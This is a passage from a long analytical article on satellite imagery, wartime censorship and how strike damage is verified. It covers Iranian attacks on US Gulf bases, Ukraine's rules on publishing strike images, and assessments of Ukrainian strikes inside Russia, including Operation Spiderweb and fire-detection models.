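Central Command declined to discuss the Post's detailed findings. A military spokesperson objected to experts calling the damage extensive or a sign of failure, saying that assessments of destruction are complex and can be misleading. The spokesperson gave no specific examples and said military leaders could provide fuller context after the war. The objection is sound in principle, but nobody could use it to correct the count without an example.

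The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog that reports to Congress, released the first official overview on 14 September, 131 days after the Post's count. According to Fortune's *The Pentagon admits that Iranian strikes damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings* (2026), the inspector general acknowledged damage to hundreds of buildings and other structures at bases in eight countries, and to dozens of aircraft and drones.

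AP later described the watchdog's total as damage from April to June. But it probably covers the whole war up to 30 June, because the report's casualty figures start on 28 February and the Post had already found 217 damaged structures by mid-April. Either way, the total supports the scale of the Post's count but does not confirm the damage to each building.

The full cost of the damage to the bases has not yet been tallied. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports equipment losses of $3.7 billion but excludes infrastructure repairs. The Wall Street Journal found initial estimates of about $400 million to rebuild the structures at the Bahrain naval base alone, according to Israel National News.

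### Were the attacks precise?

Iran chose which images to publish, so they were weak evidence of how often its weapons missed. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed the images for the Post and called the attacks precise because he saw "no random craters indicating misses". If 400 weapons had got past the defences and half had landed in empty desert, the images would still have shown no misses as long as Iran published only its hits.

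The pictures are some evidence against frequent near misses. A missile that misses a hangar by 50 metres will usually leave a crater in the same frame as the hangar, so Iran could have hidden many such misses only by choosing its frames carefully. A miss by two kilometres would fall outside the frame.

At least one impact may have been a near miss. United24 Media reported that Fabian Hinz, a missile specialist, found a large crater near living quarters at Muwaffaq Salti, a Jordanian air base that American and German troops also use. The crater's location does not establish what the missile was aimed at.

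AP's findings are better evidence that Iran's strikes were accurate, because its reporters did not rely on Iran to choose the pictures. In the first two days of the war, Iran destroyed the enclosures of radars at Camp Arifjan in Kuwait and at the Bahrain naval base. It also hit portable radars in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Hitting several targets this small is hard to explain by luck, unless Iran fired a great many weapons at each.

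Some Iranian weapons were therefore accurate, but the share that missed is unknown. Iran's missiles had often been inaccurate against Israel in 2025, and the type of weapon probably explains much of the difference. Many of the weapons fired at the Gulf bases were drones, which Decker Eveleth told the Post were much more accurate than missiles, though some did little damage because they carry small warheads.

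Goodhind went further and said that Iran had deliberately hit accommodation buildings to cause mass casualties. That inference depends on the attacks being precise, because barracks take up much of a large base and inaccurate weapons would hit some of them by chance. The repeated hits on barracks, gyms and food halls at several bases are consistent with his claim, but counting them cannot prove it, because Iran selected the pictures.

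### Empty buildings and undefended targets

Commanders had moved most people away from the exposed bases at the start of the war. The air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, which had directed American air campaigns in the region for two decades, was already empty when several missiles hit it. The strike made the building unusable but did not stop the air campaign, which the military had been running from South Carolina since the first day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

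Cancian pointed out that American forces may have let some missiles land. An interceptor is expensive and slow to replace, so it can make sense not to fire one at a missile heading for an unimportant building. His institute estimated that the United States used at least 1,060 Patriot interceptors between 28 February and 8 April, or 43% of its pre-war stock. Cancian also thought commanders might have made empty areas look occupied to draw fire. A roof damaged that way would be a sign that the deception had worked, but from above it would look like any other damaged roof.

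These possibilities weaken the argument that each damaged building was a defensive failure, but they do not show that the damage was unimportant. Commanders are very unlikely to have sacrificed an E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft that could cost up to $700 million to replace, or a missile defence radar of the type that Iran hit in Jordan, of which the Army has 13. The Fifth Fleet's headquarters moved to Florida, and an American official told the Post that its staff were unlikely to return soon.

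Cancian and other experts did not think the attacks had significantly limited the bombing of Iran. The United States could fight this war from farther away, but it may still find it harder to defend the Gulf states from there.

### Iran's satellites and its suppliers

Iran's pictures of the damage also showed that Iran could obtain sharp images of American bases while the American companies were withholding theirs. According to Asenjo Domínguez, CNN described this as the first war in which the United States had faced an enemy with satellite images almost as detailed as its own.

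Some of the pictures may have come from a Chinese satellite. The Financial Times found that a Chinese company had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. The company was probably The Earth Eye, whose TEE-01B satellite went into orbit on 6 June that year, according to Malagis. The Economist's *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran's war effort* (2026) reports that image resellers' sales records show that China Siwei, a state-owned operator, had photographed American and allied bases in high resolution. The records do not show who bought the pictures.

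On 8 May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses each of something different:

- The Earth Eye provided satellite images to Iran.
- Chang Guang, which has more than a hundred satellites, photographed American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests.
- MizarVision published images "detailing U.S. military activity".

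The sanctions probably had little effect. Chang Guang had been under American sanctions since December 2023. Spacety, another Chinese satellite company under sanctions, had recently raised $190 million from investors, some with links to the state.

Russia was another possible source of pictures of the damage. The Post had reported that Russia gave Iran intelligence for targeting American forces, and the Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged in July that both Russia and China were probably supporting Iran's efforts. Neither account establishes whether Russia supplied any pictures.

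### MizarVision's labelled images

MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, posts satellite pictures and labels the American aircraft, ships and air defence batteries in them, which it says it does with AI. Just before the war it published pictures of American F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base. It also tracked the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* after the ship left Crete, according to FlightGlobal. These pictures showed forces that Iran might attack rather than damage from Iranian attacks.

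Mike Dahm, a former US naval intelligence officer, told The Economist that AI can do two useful things with such images. The first is recognition, which means identifying a blurry object by its shape and size. In an image with 3-metre pixels, a KC-135 refuelling aircraft is about 14 pixels long and an F-15 fighter about six, so a program could easily tell them apart. An F-22 is only half a metre shorter than an F-15, so telling those two apart would require a sharper image or other clues.

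The second task is tracking changes over time. An analyst can use one expensive, sharp image to identify the aircraft at a base, and software can then count the dots in cheaper, blurrier images that arrive more often. This method can fail if different aircraft replace the first ones or if someone sets out decoys.

MizarVision does not say where its pictures come from, according to Pekingnology. A US congressional committee thought Airbus had probably taken them. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that MizarVision used a mix of Western and Chinese data. If the committee was right, MizarVision was using pictures from the same European company that journalists had turned to, and limits on American companies would not have stopped it from getting them.

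The Economist called some of the labels questionable and was not certain that AI had produced them, but it gave no error rate. Dahm noted that when researchers point out mistakes in public, the company can use their corrections to train its software. A wrong label may not matter much to someone aiming at a row of parked aircraft, but it would matter more to a journalist reporting which aircraft were there.

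Whether Iran used MizarVision's posts to choose targets is disputed. Khomenko reports in *China’s AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* that officials at the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed Iran used the company's data this way. The State Department accused the company only of publishing the images. Asia Times concludes that the public evidence does not settle the question.

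Even an old picture could have helped Iran hit the E-3. MizarVision released an image of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 25 February, and Iran hit the aircraft there in March. A picture that old would normally be useless for aiming at an aircraft, but the Post found that the E-3 had repeatedly parked in the same place on an unprotected taxiway. If an earlier image showed it there, Iran could have aimed at that place and waited for the aircraft to return. The parking pattern doesn't show that Iran did so, and Iran could have learned of the spot from another source.

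### What withholding American images denied Iran

Iran itself had published pictures of most of the damage in the Post's count, so withholding American images of that damage denied it very little new information. The damage most likely to have been new to Iran was to the ten structures that only Planet's images showed, but Iran may have known about those too and chosen not to publish pictures of them.

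Iran may have lacked quick and frequent satellite images. A published picture does not show how long after a strike Iran received it, and a few satellites cannot photograph every base every day. Recent American images might therefore still have helped Iran, but that hardly justifies withholding month-old pictures of wrecked buildings that Iranian news agencies had already posted.

The restrictions probably hampered journalists more than they hampered Iran. Some Western researchers told The Economist they were wary of Chinese suppliers with possible military ties, and others said the suppliers ignored them. Newsrooms had fewer American pictures, so they had to rely more on Iran's, which gave Iran considerable influence over which damage the American public saw.

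### The attack on Muwaffaq Salti

Iran attacked Muwaffaq Salti with ballistic missiles and drones on 17 July, during renewed fighting. Central Command announced the next day that two American service members had been killed "in Jordan" and that one was missing, according to The Aviationist (2026). Iran's military and unnamed American officials identified the base. The death toll later rose to four, according to The Jerusalem Post.

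The military disclosed the deaths within a day but did not describe the damage to the base. The New York Times reconstructed it later in July by comparing Iranian satellite images, which showed damage to at least 20 structures, with videos from the ground and blurrier pictures from NASA and the European Space Agency. The newspaper dated the destruction of one hangar to between a Wednesday and a Friday. It also found damage from the previous two weeks at eight other sites linked to US forces. The Pentagon declined to comment on satellite images, citing operational security.

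The newspaper used much the same method as the Post had in the spring. More than four months after Planet began delaying its images, Iran could still photograph the base, and American reporters needed Iran's pictures to describe the damage in detail.

Satellite images were less useful for showing damage to aircraft. After another attack on the base, a CBS reporter wrote on X that an A-10 attack aircraft had lost a wing and about eight F-15s had suffered light damage, according to The Free Press Journal. The F-15s soon returned to service. Such light damage would be hard to see even in a sharp satellite image.

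Iran's claims about aircraft were also less reliable than its pictures of buildings. On 30 July the Revolutionary Guards said their missiles had destroyed three F-35 fighters. Central Command denied it, and the Institute for the Study of War (2026) called the claim false. An F-35 is about 16 metres long, less than two pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, so the free images that had helped confirm damage to buildings could not show whether the jets had been destroyed.

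## Ukraine's control of images of Russian strikes

Russia has been firing missiles and drones at Ukraine since February 2022, and millions of people there can film where the weapons land. Ukraine lets journalists show damage to most civilian buildings within hours. Its rules for military sites and power plants are much stricter, and since 2024 it has also tried to limit what satellite companies sell.

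### What journalists may show

CEDEM's *Legal Guide for Journalists* (2024), a handbook from a Ukrainian media-law group, sets out the waiting periods that the government and Ukrainian media agreed to on 27 April 2022. Journalists may film as soon as it is safe, but must wait three hours before publishing pictures of a civilian site and 12 hours for a military site. The agreement also advised military administrations to tell the press more about the destruction within 24 hours, according to Ukrinform's *Journalists allowed to show military sites struck by enemy with 12-hour delay*.

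An older military order is stricter. The Armed Forces of Ukraine (2022) issued Order No. 73 on 3 March 2022 and amended it as recently as January 2025. The order restricts information about the results of missile and air strikes on military targets and critical infrastructure, with no time limit, until the General Staff or another state body has made them public.

The two sets of rules conflict. Under the agreement, a newspaper could show a bombed barracks after 12 hours, but under the order it might have to wait indefinitely. The three-hour wait for civilian sites would seem to apply to a power station, but a power station is also critical infrastructure. The Armed Forces of Ukraine (2024) are closer to the order in their advice cards, where they tell journalists not to publish data on shelling or casualties before official sources do.

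Local practice varies. Yulia Napolska, who represents the press-freedom group Institute of Mass Information in the Kharkiv region, said that reports there come out after three hours, or sooner if a local official publishes first. In Sumy the wait is one hour. Journalists are barred from military sites in Kharkiv, so the 12-hour rule makes little difference to them.

The military's reasons are similar to the Israeli censor's. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Recommendations for journalists regarding the organization of work at military facilities* (2022) warns that giving the exact address of a place that missiles hit or missed means "adjusting the fire for the enemy". It suggests writing "outskirts of the city" instead. Media Center Ukraine's *Photos and videos from the sites of attacks on civilian targets* (2023) reports that in November 2023 the southern command urged people not to post during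 air raids, and criticised members of parliament as well as ordinary residents for doing so.

A three-hour wait makes sense as protection during a raid. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 540 kilometres in that time, so most drones in the air when the first one lands will have come down before the press can show where it hit. The wait protects much less against another attack the next day. But it is far shorter than Planet's original 96-hour delay, and much less restrictive than Moscow's May 2026 ban on sharing the aftermath of drone attacks.

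Journalists who break the order can lose their military accreditation. The defence ministry withdrew it from journalists at CNN, Sky News and the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske after they reported from newly liberated Kherson in 2022.

Ukraine has also acted against public webcams, which can show an impact live. In January 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine, the domestic intelligence agency, said it had blocked about 10,000 internet-connected cameras since the invasion. It had just disabled two cameras in Kyiv, which it said Russian intelligence had hacked to watch air defences during a missile attack.

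### Who goes to prison

On 24 March 2022 parliament added Article 114-2 to the criminal code. Sharing unpublished information about weapons shipments carries three to five years in prison. Revealing where troops are or where they are moving carries five to eight years, if someone could identify the place. The penalty rises to between eight and 12 years if the offender acted for money, as part of a group or to help Russia, or if the consequences were grave.

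Article 114-2 of Ukraine's Criminal Code doesn't mention damage, so posting a picture of a bombed block of flats breaks it only if the picture also reveals troops or weapons. People who film strikes are at risk mainly when they show air defences at work. A court in Odesa gave a suspended five-year sentence to a Chinese blogger who had filmed them and described the time, place and results of the hits (Starko, 2024, *Аналіз практики застосування ст. 114-2 Кримінального кодексу України*).

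Starko examined 112 guilty verdicts from 2022 and 2023, and only seven concerned air defences or the results of their fire. In 71 cases the motive was ideological, such as sympathy for Russia, while 13 people acted carelessly or on impulse. Movchan and Hel (2026), in *Проблеми караності несанкціонованого поширення військово значущої інформації (ст. 114-2 КК)*, examined 317 verdicts from 2022 to 2025. The courts granted probation in 111 cases and required the offender to serve the sentence in the other 206. Movchan and Hel argue that prison is too harsh for chance witnesses and thoughtless bloggers, and want the law to allow fines. They also think the courts have been too lenient with people who deliberately helped Russia.

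Some of these cases are good evidence that information from inside Ukraine has guided Russian weapons. In three of Starko's verdicts, the shared information led to missile strikes that killed soldiers and civilians. Movchan and Hel describe a man who gave Russian intelligence the positions of Ukrainian troops. He had tried for six months to get Russia to attack a group of garages where troops were based, and he was pleased when 11 missiles hit them.

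But that man was an informer reporting privately, so making newspapers wait three hours would not have stopped him. The authorities' claims about public posts are often weaker. When the Security Service of Ukraine arrested a TikTok user for filming air defences over Odesa, it said only that Russia "could have used" the footage to adjust later strikes.

### The Retroville shopping centre

On 20 March 2022 Russia struck Retroville, a shopping centre in north-west Kyiv, killing at least eight people. The next day Ukraine's Security Service released a video of a man who admitted posting on TikTok the location of Ukrainian forces beside the centre. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Kyiv shopping centre bombed* (2022) states that the attack came after the TikTok footage appeared, and LB.ua (2022) says it came "shortly after".

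The gap was in fact more than three weeks. *Ukrainian security forces apprehend tik-toker who posted photos* (Romanenko, 2022) reports that the man said he had posted on 24 February, the first day of the invasion. SBS's *Russia says it bombed a Kyiv shopping centre* (2022) reports that Russia said Ukrainian forces were using the centre to store rockets and reload launchers. If launchers were operating there in March, a drone or an informer could have found them without an old video. The video might still have drawn Russia's attention to the place, but the only public evidence for that is the order of events.

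Even if the video did guide the missile, it supports censoring images of troops rather than images of damage. It showed forces at the site before the strike, as pictures from the Chinese company MizarVision did at American bases. Russia could have learned from a picture of the ruins whether it needed to attack again.

Reporters at the ruins were in danger. On 23 March Russian mortar fire killed Oksana Baulina, a journalist for The Insider, while she was looking at the earlier damage, according to the Ukrainian Association of Professional Photographers. The danger is a good reason to keep people away from a fresh strike site, but it is irrelevant to when reporters should publish.

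Russia's defenders have also used the Retroville story. After Russia bombed a hardware store in Kharkiv in May 2024, TikTok users posted a 2022 picture of military equipment at Retroville as proof that Ukraine had parked vehicles beside the store. The Institute of Mass Information found at least five such videos, one with over a million views.

In April 2025 the Ukrainian General Staff released a video dramatising how news reports could help Russia choose targets. A reporter describes a drone factory on camera, Russian agents pass on the coordinates, and a missile hits the building. The case was invented, so it doesn't add to the evidence that this happens. After journalists criticised the video, the General Staff said it had not meant to blame them and promised to revise it, according to UNN's *Are journalists to blame for Russian shelling?*.

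### Satellite orders before and after strikes

In 2024 The Atlantic published Wood's *A Suspicious Pattern Alarming The Ukrainian Military*. An unnamed Ukrainian military source told Wood that an American company's satellite would photograph a site, and a missile would land there days or weeks later. Sometimes a satellite would then photograph the site again, perhaps to check the damage. The source thought this had happened too often to be chance.

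Satellite companies keep searchable archives of pictures with dates and coordinates, so outsiders can look for this pattern. Mind.ua's *US satellite companies may have sold data to Russia* reports that someone requested images of a military airfield near Myrhorod before Russia hit it on 2 April 2022. Wood also spoke to a satellite image specialist, but accounts of the specialist's findings differ. Kyiv Post says he identified more than 350 probable cases in the first year of the war. A summary on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website says he identified 350 strikes deep inside Ukraine, which would make 350 the number of strikes he examined, not the number of suspicious matches.

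Molfar, a Ukrainian open-source intelligence company, then did its own count, examining 321 missile strikes between the invasion and the end of 2022 in areas away from the fighting. In 277 cases, or 86%, someone had ordered images of the exact location in the few days before the strike. On average, the strike came two to three days after the order, according to Euromaidan Press (2024).

These figures mean little unless we also know how often people ordered images of the same places when no missile followed. Suppose customers order pictures of a site at random, on average once every three and a half days. The chance of at least one order in the week before a strike is 1 − exp(−7/3.5), or about 86%. When there is one, the latest order comes an average of 2.4 days before the strike. So if "a few days" means up to a week, Molfar's figures are what we would expect even if no customer was working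 for Russia.

Orders that frequent are plausible for central Kyiv or a large airfield in 2022, when armies, newspapers and aid groups all wanted pictures, but less plausible for an isolated depot. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said that Ukraine buys such images, as all countries do, according to Nordot. Repeated attacks could also inflate the count, because a newspaper's order for pictures of the first strike would come before the second strike.

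A better test would compare Molfar's 86% with the rate for similar sites that Russia did not attack, or for the same sites in quiet weeks. The companies' customer records could also show who placed the orders. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Satellite cos. sell images of Ukrainian locations later targeted by Russian missiles* (2024) reports that none of the eight companies asked about Molfar's findings responded.

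Budanov also said that Russia had used commercial images before. He was in a position to know, though he gave no example. Russia had a reason to buy them, because Ukraine's armed forces say Russia's satellites have limited capabilities, and it could have ordered them through third parties. It probably did get some images this way, but the timing of the orders does not show how many strikes they helped. Images taken after a strike are even weaker evidence, because news organisations also want them.

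### The agreement of May 2024

On 1 May 2024 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it would work with satellite companies to limit images of Ukrainian territory. Reports differ on how far the work had progressed. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Ministry to work with large satellite company* (2024) describes a meeting with one unnamed company to discuss limits. Ukrainian News quotes Kateryna Chernohorenko, a deputy defence minister, thanking partners for their "readiness to sign" a memorandum, which suggests that they had not yet signed. The Kyiv Independent says the ministry had already signed a memorandum with several companies, and CJR later said the same.

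Chernohorenko was concerned that Russia could order images through shell companies. A general limit on images would solve that problem, because satellite companies would not have to work out who was behind each order, but it would also affect journalists and researchers. None of these reports specifies which areas the limits covered or how long the delays were, so the agreement's effect on what people could buy is unknown.

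The ministry also planned to extend its contract to buy recent images of Ukraine from the company. Like the US government in 2026, it was therefore a customer asking a supplier to restrict sales to others. The agreement could not affect the free Sentinel images, which Ukraine does not control.

### Six days without American images

The American suspension of March 2025 was a different kind of control, because it kept images from Ukraine's own forces. After President Trump paused intelligence and military aid, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages the US government's satellite images, cut off Ukraine's access to its portal for commercial pictures, including those from Maxar (now Vantor). A military source told Seyler (2025) of ABC News that Ukraine lost access on 6 March.

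After the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery, satellite companies could still photograph the country, according to several industry sources in Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). The suspension did not stop the companies from selling pictures to newspapers, so it did little to hide the damage from Russian strikes.

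Before it lost access, Ukraine had used the images to target strategic sites in Russia and near the front line, according to the National Space Facilities Control and Test Center's *Maxar restores Ukrainian users' access to GEGD satellite images*. It had also used them to monitor the damage its attacks did to Russian infrastructure. Users reported that access was back on 12 March, the day after American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*. A six-day gap matters more for finding troops near the front than for assessing damage to a factory.

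### What stays hidden

Ukraine's controls do not conceal the destruction of its cities, because United Nations analysts and academic researchers publish maps of the damage. These maps appear too late to help Russia correct its fire during a raid.

The controls affect which strikes the public sees. Suppose Russia hits 50 civilian and 50 military sites, and the press shows 90% of the civilian damage but 10% of the military damage. Civilian sites would then make up 90% of the published cases. Russian propagandists have claimed that Ukraine bans foreign media footage because it might confirm that Russia hits only military targets. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, replied that thousands of public photos and videos show damage to civilian infrastructure. These pictures disprove the claim that Russia hits only military targets, but they aren't a reliable basis for estimating what share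 of Russian strikes hit civilian sites.

Power plants are the hardest case, because both Russia and the Ukrainian public want to know how badly the strikes have damaged them. Officials have not hidden the overall toll. By late 2025, RBC-Ukraine had reported that Russian strikes had damaged all of the country's major thermal and hydroelectric plants. Officials are more careful about particular strikes. After a large attack in February 2026, the Ukrainian Ministry of Energy's *Briefing by First Deputy Minister of Energy Artem Nekrasov on Operational Situation* (2026) named the regions that had lost power, but not the plants or substations that Russia had hit.

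Until 28 October 2024, the ministry published daily figures for each region on how many customers had lost gas or electricity and how many had service restored. It then stopped publishing the regional figures, and cut its data further on 27 March 2025. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, has asked it to resume, arguing that the figures are valuable to the public when so little other information is available.

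The security argument for withholding regional outage figures is stronger than the one for banning a photograph of a power plant's damaged roof. Russia may be able to photograph the roof from orbit, but the picture won't show how much electricity the plant can still produce. Outage figures come closer to a functional damage assessment because they can show whether a strike cut off a city and how quickly engineers restored the supply. They reveal less when several strikes have hit the same grid or when other regions can send power. Russia can also learn something from blackout schedules and residents' posts, which Ukraine can't keep secret without making daily life much harder.

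Bukvy's *Ukraine restricts public access to electricity market trading data* reports a later restriction that could hide how much power producers have to sell. According to DiXi Group, the government also amended the disclosure rules for state-owned companies in October 2025, under a policy that lets it permit critical infrastructure operators to withhold information during martial law.

Officials can also cite security as a reason to withhold spending figures. In July 2026 the Institute of Mass Information (2026) reported that the Odesa regional military administration had refused to tell journalists at Nikcenter how much it had spent on fortifications. The institute's lawyers thought the refusal was unlawful because at least some of the information should be public. A map of the fortifications would clearly help Russia, but it is much harder to see how a regional spending total would.

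## Ukrainian strikes inside Russia

Ukraine restricts pictures of its own damaged military sites but readily publicises the damage its drones and missiles do in Russia. The Russian authorities try to limit what people there film and post. They also classified most of the country's oil statistics after the invasion, so outsiders have had to judge the strikes from videos, satellite data and industry sources.

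### Regional bans

Russia has no federal law against publishing the results of drone strikes. Lawmakers considered one in 2023 but dropped the idea, reportedly after the Kremlin chose to keep "a balance between information security and freedom", according to Meduza's *Russian regions begin fining residents for posting drone strike footage* (2025). Regional governments have issued their own bans instead. Mediazona's *Russians who film Ukrainian attacks and post them on social media* (2026) reports that Kursk and Leningrad regions were among the first, in early 2024. Restrictions were in force in 33 regions by the end of August 2025 and in at least 64 by April 2026.

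The bans vary in scope. Dagestan's covers a drone's type, flight path and crash site, according to Dosh's *Dagestan Bans Publishing Photos and Videos of Drone Attacks and Certain Objects*. Belgorod, on the Ukrainian border, forbids people to share anything about an attack before officials confirm it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian border region bans public discussion of Ukrainian shelling* (2025). Moscow's ban of May 2026 has no end date and exempts the defence ministry, the mayor and the city government, as Meduza's *Moscow orders media blackout on drone-strike and terrorist-attack aftermath photos* (2026) reports. Officials there can therefore choose which damage to show.

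Individuals usually pay fines of 1,000 to 5,000 roubles for a first offence, while organisations can pay up to a million. Police also make people apologise on camera. After Ukrainian missiles hit a military plant in Volgograd on 27 June 2026, police detained three residents within a day or so. One had just left school and posted a clip to a channel with 60 subscribers. Another had sent a video of the smoke to a work chat.

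Russian officials say that videos can reveal where a drone landed and how well the air defences work. Ukraine makes the same argument, which is sound for footage of air defences. But Volgograd's ban had been in place for nearly a year and a half when the missiles struck, and local groups still had footage almost immediately, which Ukrainian channels later picked up. The bans may still have persuaded other witnesses not to post.

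Russian authorities also switch off mobile internet across whole cities or regions during drone alerts, which they say stops drones from using the phone network to navigate. A witness can still save a video and post it later over a fixed connection, so a shutdown probably delays more footage than it suppresses.

### Fires and falling debris

Officials seldom deny fires that a whole town can see. In November 2026 the governor of Leningrad region said a drone attack had set the Kirishi refinery on fire and killed a woman, according to Reuters' *Recent Ukrainian Attacks Have Reduced Russia's Oil Processing Capacity By 30%* (2026). More often, regional officials say air defences shot down the drones and falling debris started the fire.

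Falling debris does sometimes cause the damage, and a picture of a burning tank can't show whether it did. Repeated damage to the same equipment is better evidence. If debris fell at random over a refinery of four square kilometres, each piece would have a one in 400 chance of landing on a unit that covers a hectare. Ukrainian drones struck one such unit at Kstovo, near Nizhny Novgorod, on 20 May 2026 and again on 2 July. But a drone that loses a wing in its final dive would also come down close to its target, so "debris" and "hit" can describe nearly the same event.

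In *The Cost of Industrial Destruction*, Mikula and Sabatini (2026) sorted 142 reported attacks on Russian refineries between June 2022 and May 2026 into 101 direct hits, 27 suspected hits and 14 cases of falling debris. They worked from written descriptions of each event and did not inspect the damage, so these figures do not measure how often officials were right about debris.

### Operation Spiderweb

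On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, in an attack it called Operation Spiderweb. The SBU said the drones had hit 41 aircraft. It also said they had disabled 34% of Russia's cruise missile bombers and done about $7 billion of damage, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Destroyed Russian bombers seen in first satellite images after Ukrainian drone strike*.

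Russia's defence ministry said that it had repelled the attacks in the Ivanovo, Ryazan and Amur regions, and that several aircraft had caught fire in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions. A few days later Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them.

Cloud delayed clear optical pictures, so the first useful satellite images were Umbra's radar images of Belaya, the base in Irkutsk region. According to Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers*, imagery consultant Chris Biggers identified eight bombers that had been hit there: four Tu-95MS, one of them only damaged, and four Tu-22M3. By the morning of 2 June, The Insider had added video from Olenya, the base in Murmansk region, and counted 12 damaged bombers and one transport aircraft.

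Sharp optical images of both bases followed on 4 June. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) describes the remains of three Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 at Belaya, and burn marks from five aircraft at Olenya. Russia had already removed one wreck at Olenya, so a picture taken a week later might have shown much less.

The radar images had therefore given nearly the same count at Belaya about two days earlier. The main uncertainty was the fourth Tu-95. Analysts first thought Russia had repaired or replaced it, then concluded it was also a wreck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drones Wipe Out 13 Russian Warplanes in Deep Strikes*. Later totals differ slightly, partly for this reason. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, reports 11 destroyed bombers and one transport aircraft, while the Polish research institute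 OSW confirmed 12 bombers destroyed or damaged.

Some of the gap between 12 and 41 comes from the difference between hitting an aircraft and destroying it. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found up to 23 affected aircraft in the drones' video, while satellite images showed 15 destroyed. A drone can land on a wing and fail to explode, and shrapnel holes are too small to see from orbit. That still leaves 18 claimed hits without public evidence. Ukraine's General Staff later confirmed 11 destroyed bombers, according to Lorenz and Piotrowski's *Ukraine Attacks Strategic Bomber Bases in Russia*.

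The SBU's percentage was further from the truth. Forty-one aircraft are 34% of a fleet of about 120. OSW's estimate that the 12 bombers made up nearly 10% of the fleet's strike potential implies a fleet of about that size. The SBU therefore seems to have counted every aircraft it claimed to have hit as a disabled bomber, although some of the 41 were radar aircraft.

Ryabkov's statement was also wrong, because nobody can repair a burnt-out airframe, and Russia stopped building both types decades ago. The defence ministry's account was more accurate. An image from 2 June showed no obvious damage at the Dyagilevo base in the Ryazan region. The attack in the Amur region failed when a truck carrying the drones exploded. But video shows drones reaching two A-50 radar aircraft, probably at Ivanovo, where the ministry had said it repelled the attack. At least one of them was missing some engines,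 so Russia may have lost little there.

### Finding fires from orbit

Heat sensors can detect fires at oil depots more easily than fires at bomber bases, because a depot can burn for days while a base burns for a few hours. NASA's FIRMS service publishes hot spots detected by VIIRS and by the older MODIS instrument, whose pixels are a kilometre across.

Satellite sensors can detect small fires because hot surfaces radiate strongly in the infrared. At a wavelength of about 4 micrometres, a surface at 730°C emits roughly 4,500 times as much radiation as the same area of ground at 27°C. At night, a fire of only 30 square metres would therefore double the signal from a VIIRS pixel covering 140,000 square metres.

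The same sensitivity causes false alarms at refineries, which burn off waste gas in flares. After one attack on Kirishi in 2026, The Insider published FIRMS data that placed one of the hot spots at the refinery's flare system. That hot spot could have been a fire or routine flaring.

Missed fires are a bigger problem, and they make the lack of a hot spot poor evidence that nothing burned. Mikula and Sabatini looked for hot spots within five kilometres of a refinery on the days of 89 verified direct hits and found them in seven cases (7.9%). On an ordinary day shortly before a strike the rate was 3.9%, so about half of the seven might have appeared anyway. Cloud hides some fires, and others burn out before a satellite passes. The ordinary rate is also surprisingly low for plants that flare gas continuously, so the data may have excluded known permanent heat sources and some real fires along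 with them.

### The Economist's models

The Economist has built two models that use these hot spots. The first covers Ukraine and must separate war fires from burning stubble, factories and other ordinary heat. Small Wars Journal's *Fire Detection as a Proxy for Combat* (2026) explains that it consists of 100 machine-learning models trained on pre-war fires. Each one predicts how much fire a place would have without a war. The program classifies an event as war-related if the real fires exceed the predictions of at least 95 of these models. According to The Economist, it found 14,068 such events in almost a year from the start of the invasion.

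A fire that passes this test does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being war-related. All 100 models were trained on peacetime fires, so an unusually dry summer could make most of them wrong at once.

The second model uses the strength and pattern of fires near strategic sites, together with internet disruption nearby, to detect strikes inside Russia. An outage may mean that an explosion cut the power. An official shutdown could also appear in the disruption data, so a measure that slows the spread of videos might help a program detect the attack. But if officials switch off the internet across a whole region, the outage won't help identify which of several fires a drone started.

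The Economist's *Ukrainian strikes are inflicting pain deep inside Russia* (2026) compares the model's results with records from ACLED, a project that logs conflict events from reports. ACLED recorded 658 strikes at least 100 kilometres inside Russia in 2025. The model flagged about three times as many, but only 44% more when the newspaper counted each target once.

The Economist attributes most of the difference to repeated attacks on the same sites. Ukraine did strike the Tuapse refinery on the Black Sea four times between 16 April and 1 May 2026, according to Re: Russia (2026). But a flare that brightens every few weeks, or a tank fire that clouds temporarily hide, could also look like a series of attacks. The 44% figure is therefore more trustworthy than the threefold one, but the article gives no false alarm rate for either.

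Meduza (2026) counted far fewer strikes by using only videos that volunteers had matched to a location, and by merging reports close together in time and place. It found about 35 a month in 2025, or 420 in the year, and 32 a month in early 2026. It concluded that the campaign had not intensified, whereas ACLED's records put 2026 on course for more than 800 strikes.

Censorship could explain part of this disagreement. The number of regions with filming bans nearly doubled between August 2025 and April 2026, so real strikes might have increased even if the number filmed stayed steady. Meduza warns that its method misses strikes on industrial sites far from towns, though it does not mention the bans as a cause. Heat sensors do not depend on witnesses, but Meduza thinks they can usually only confirm an attack that people already know about, unless it causes a large fire at a refinery or depot.

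### Whether the refinery stopped

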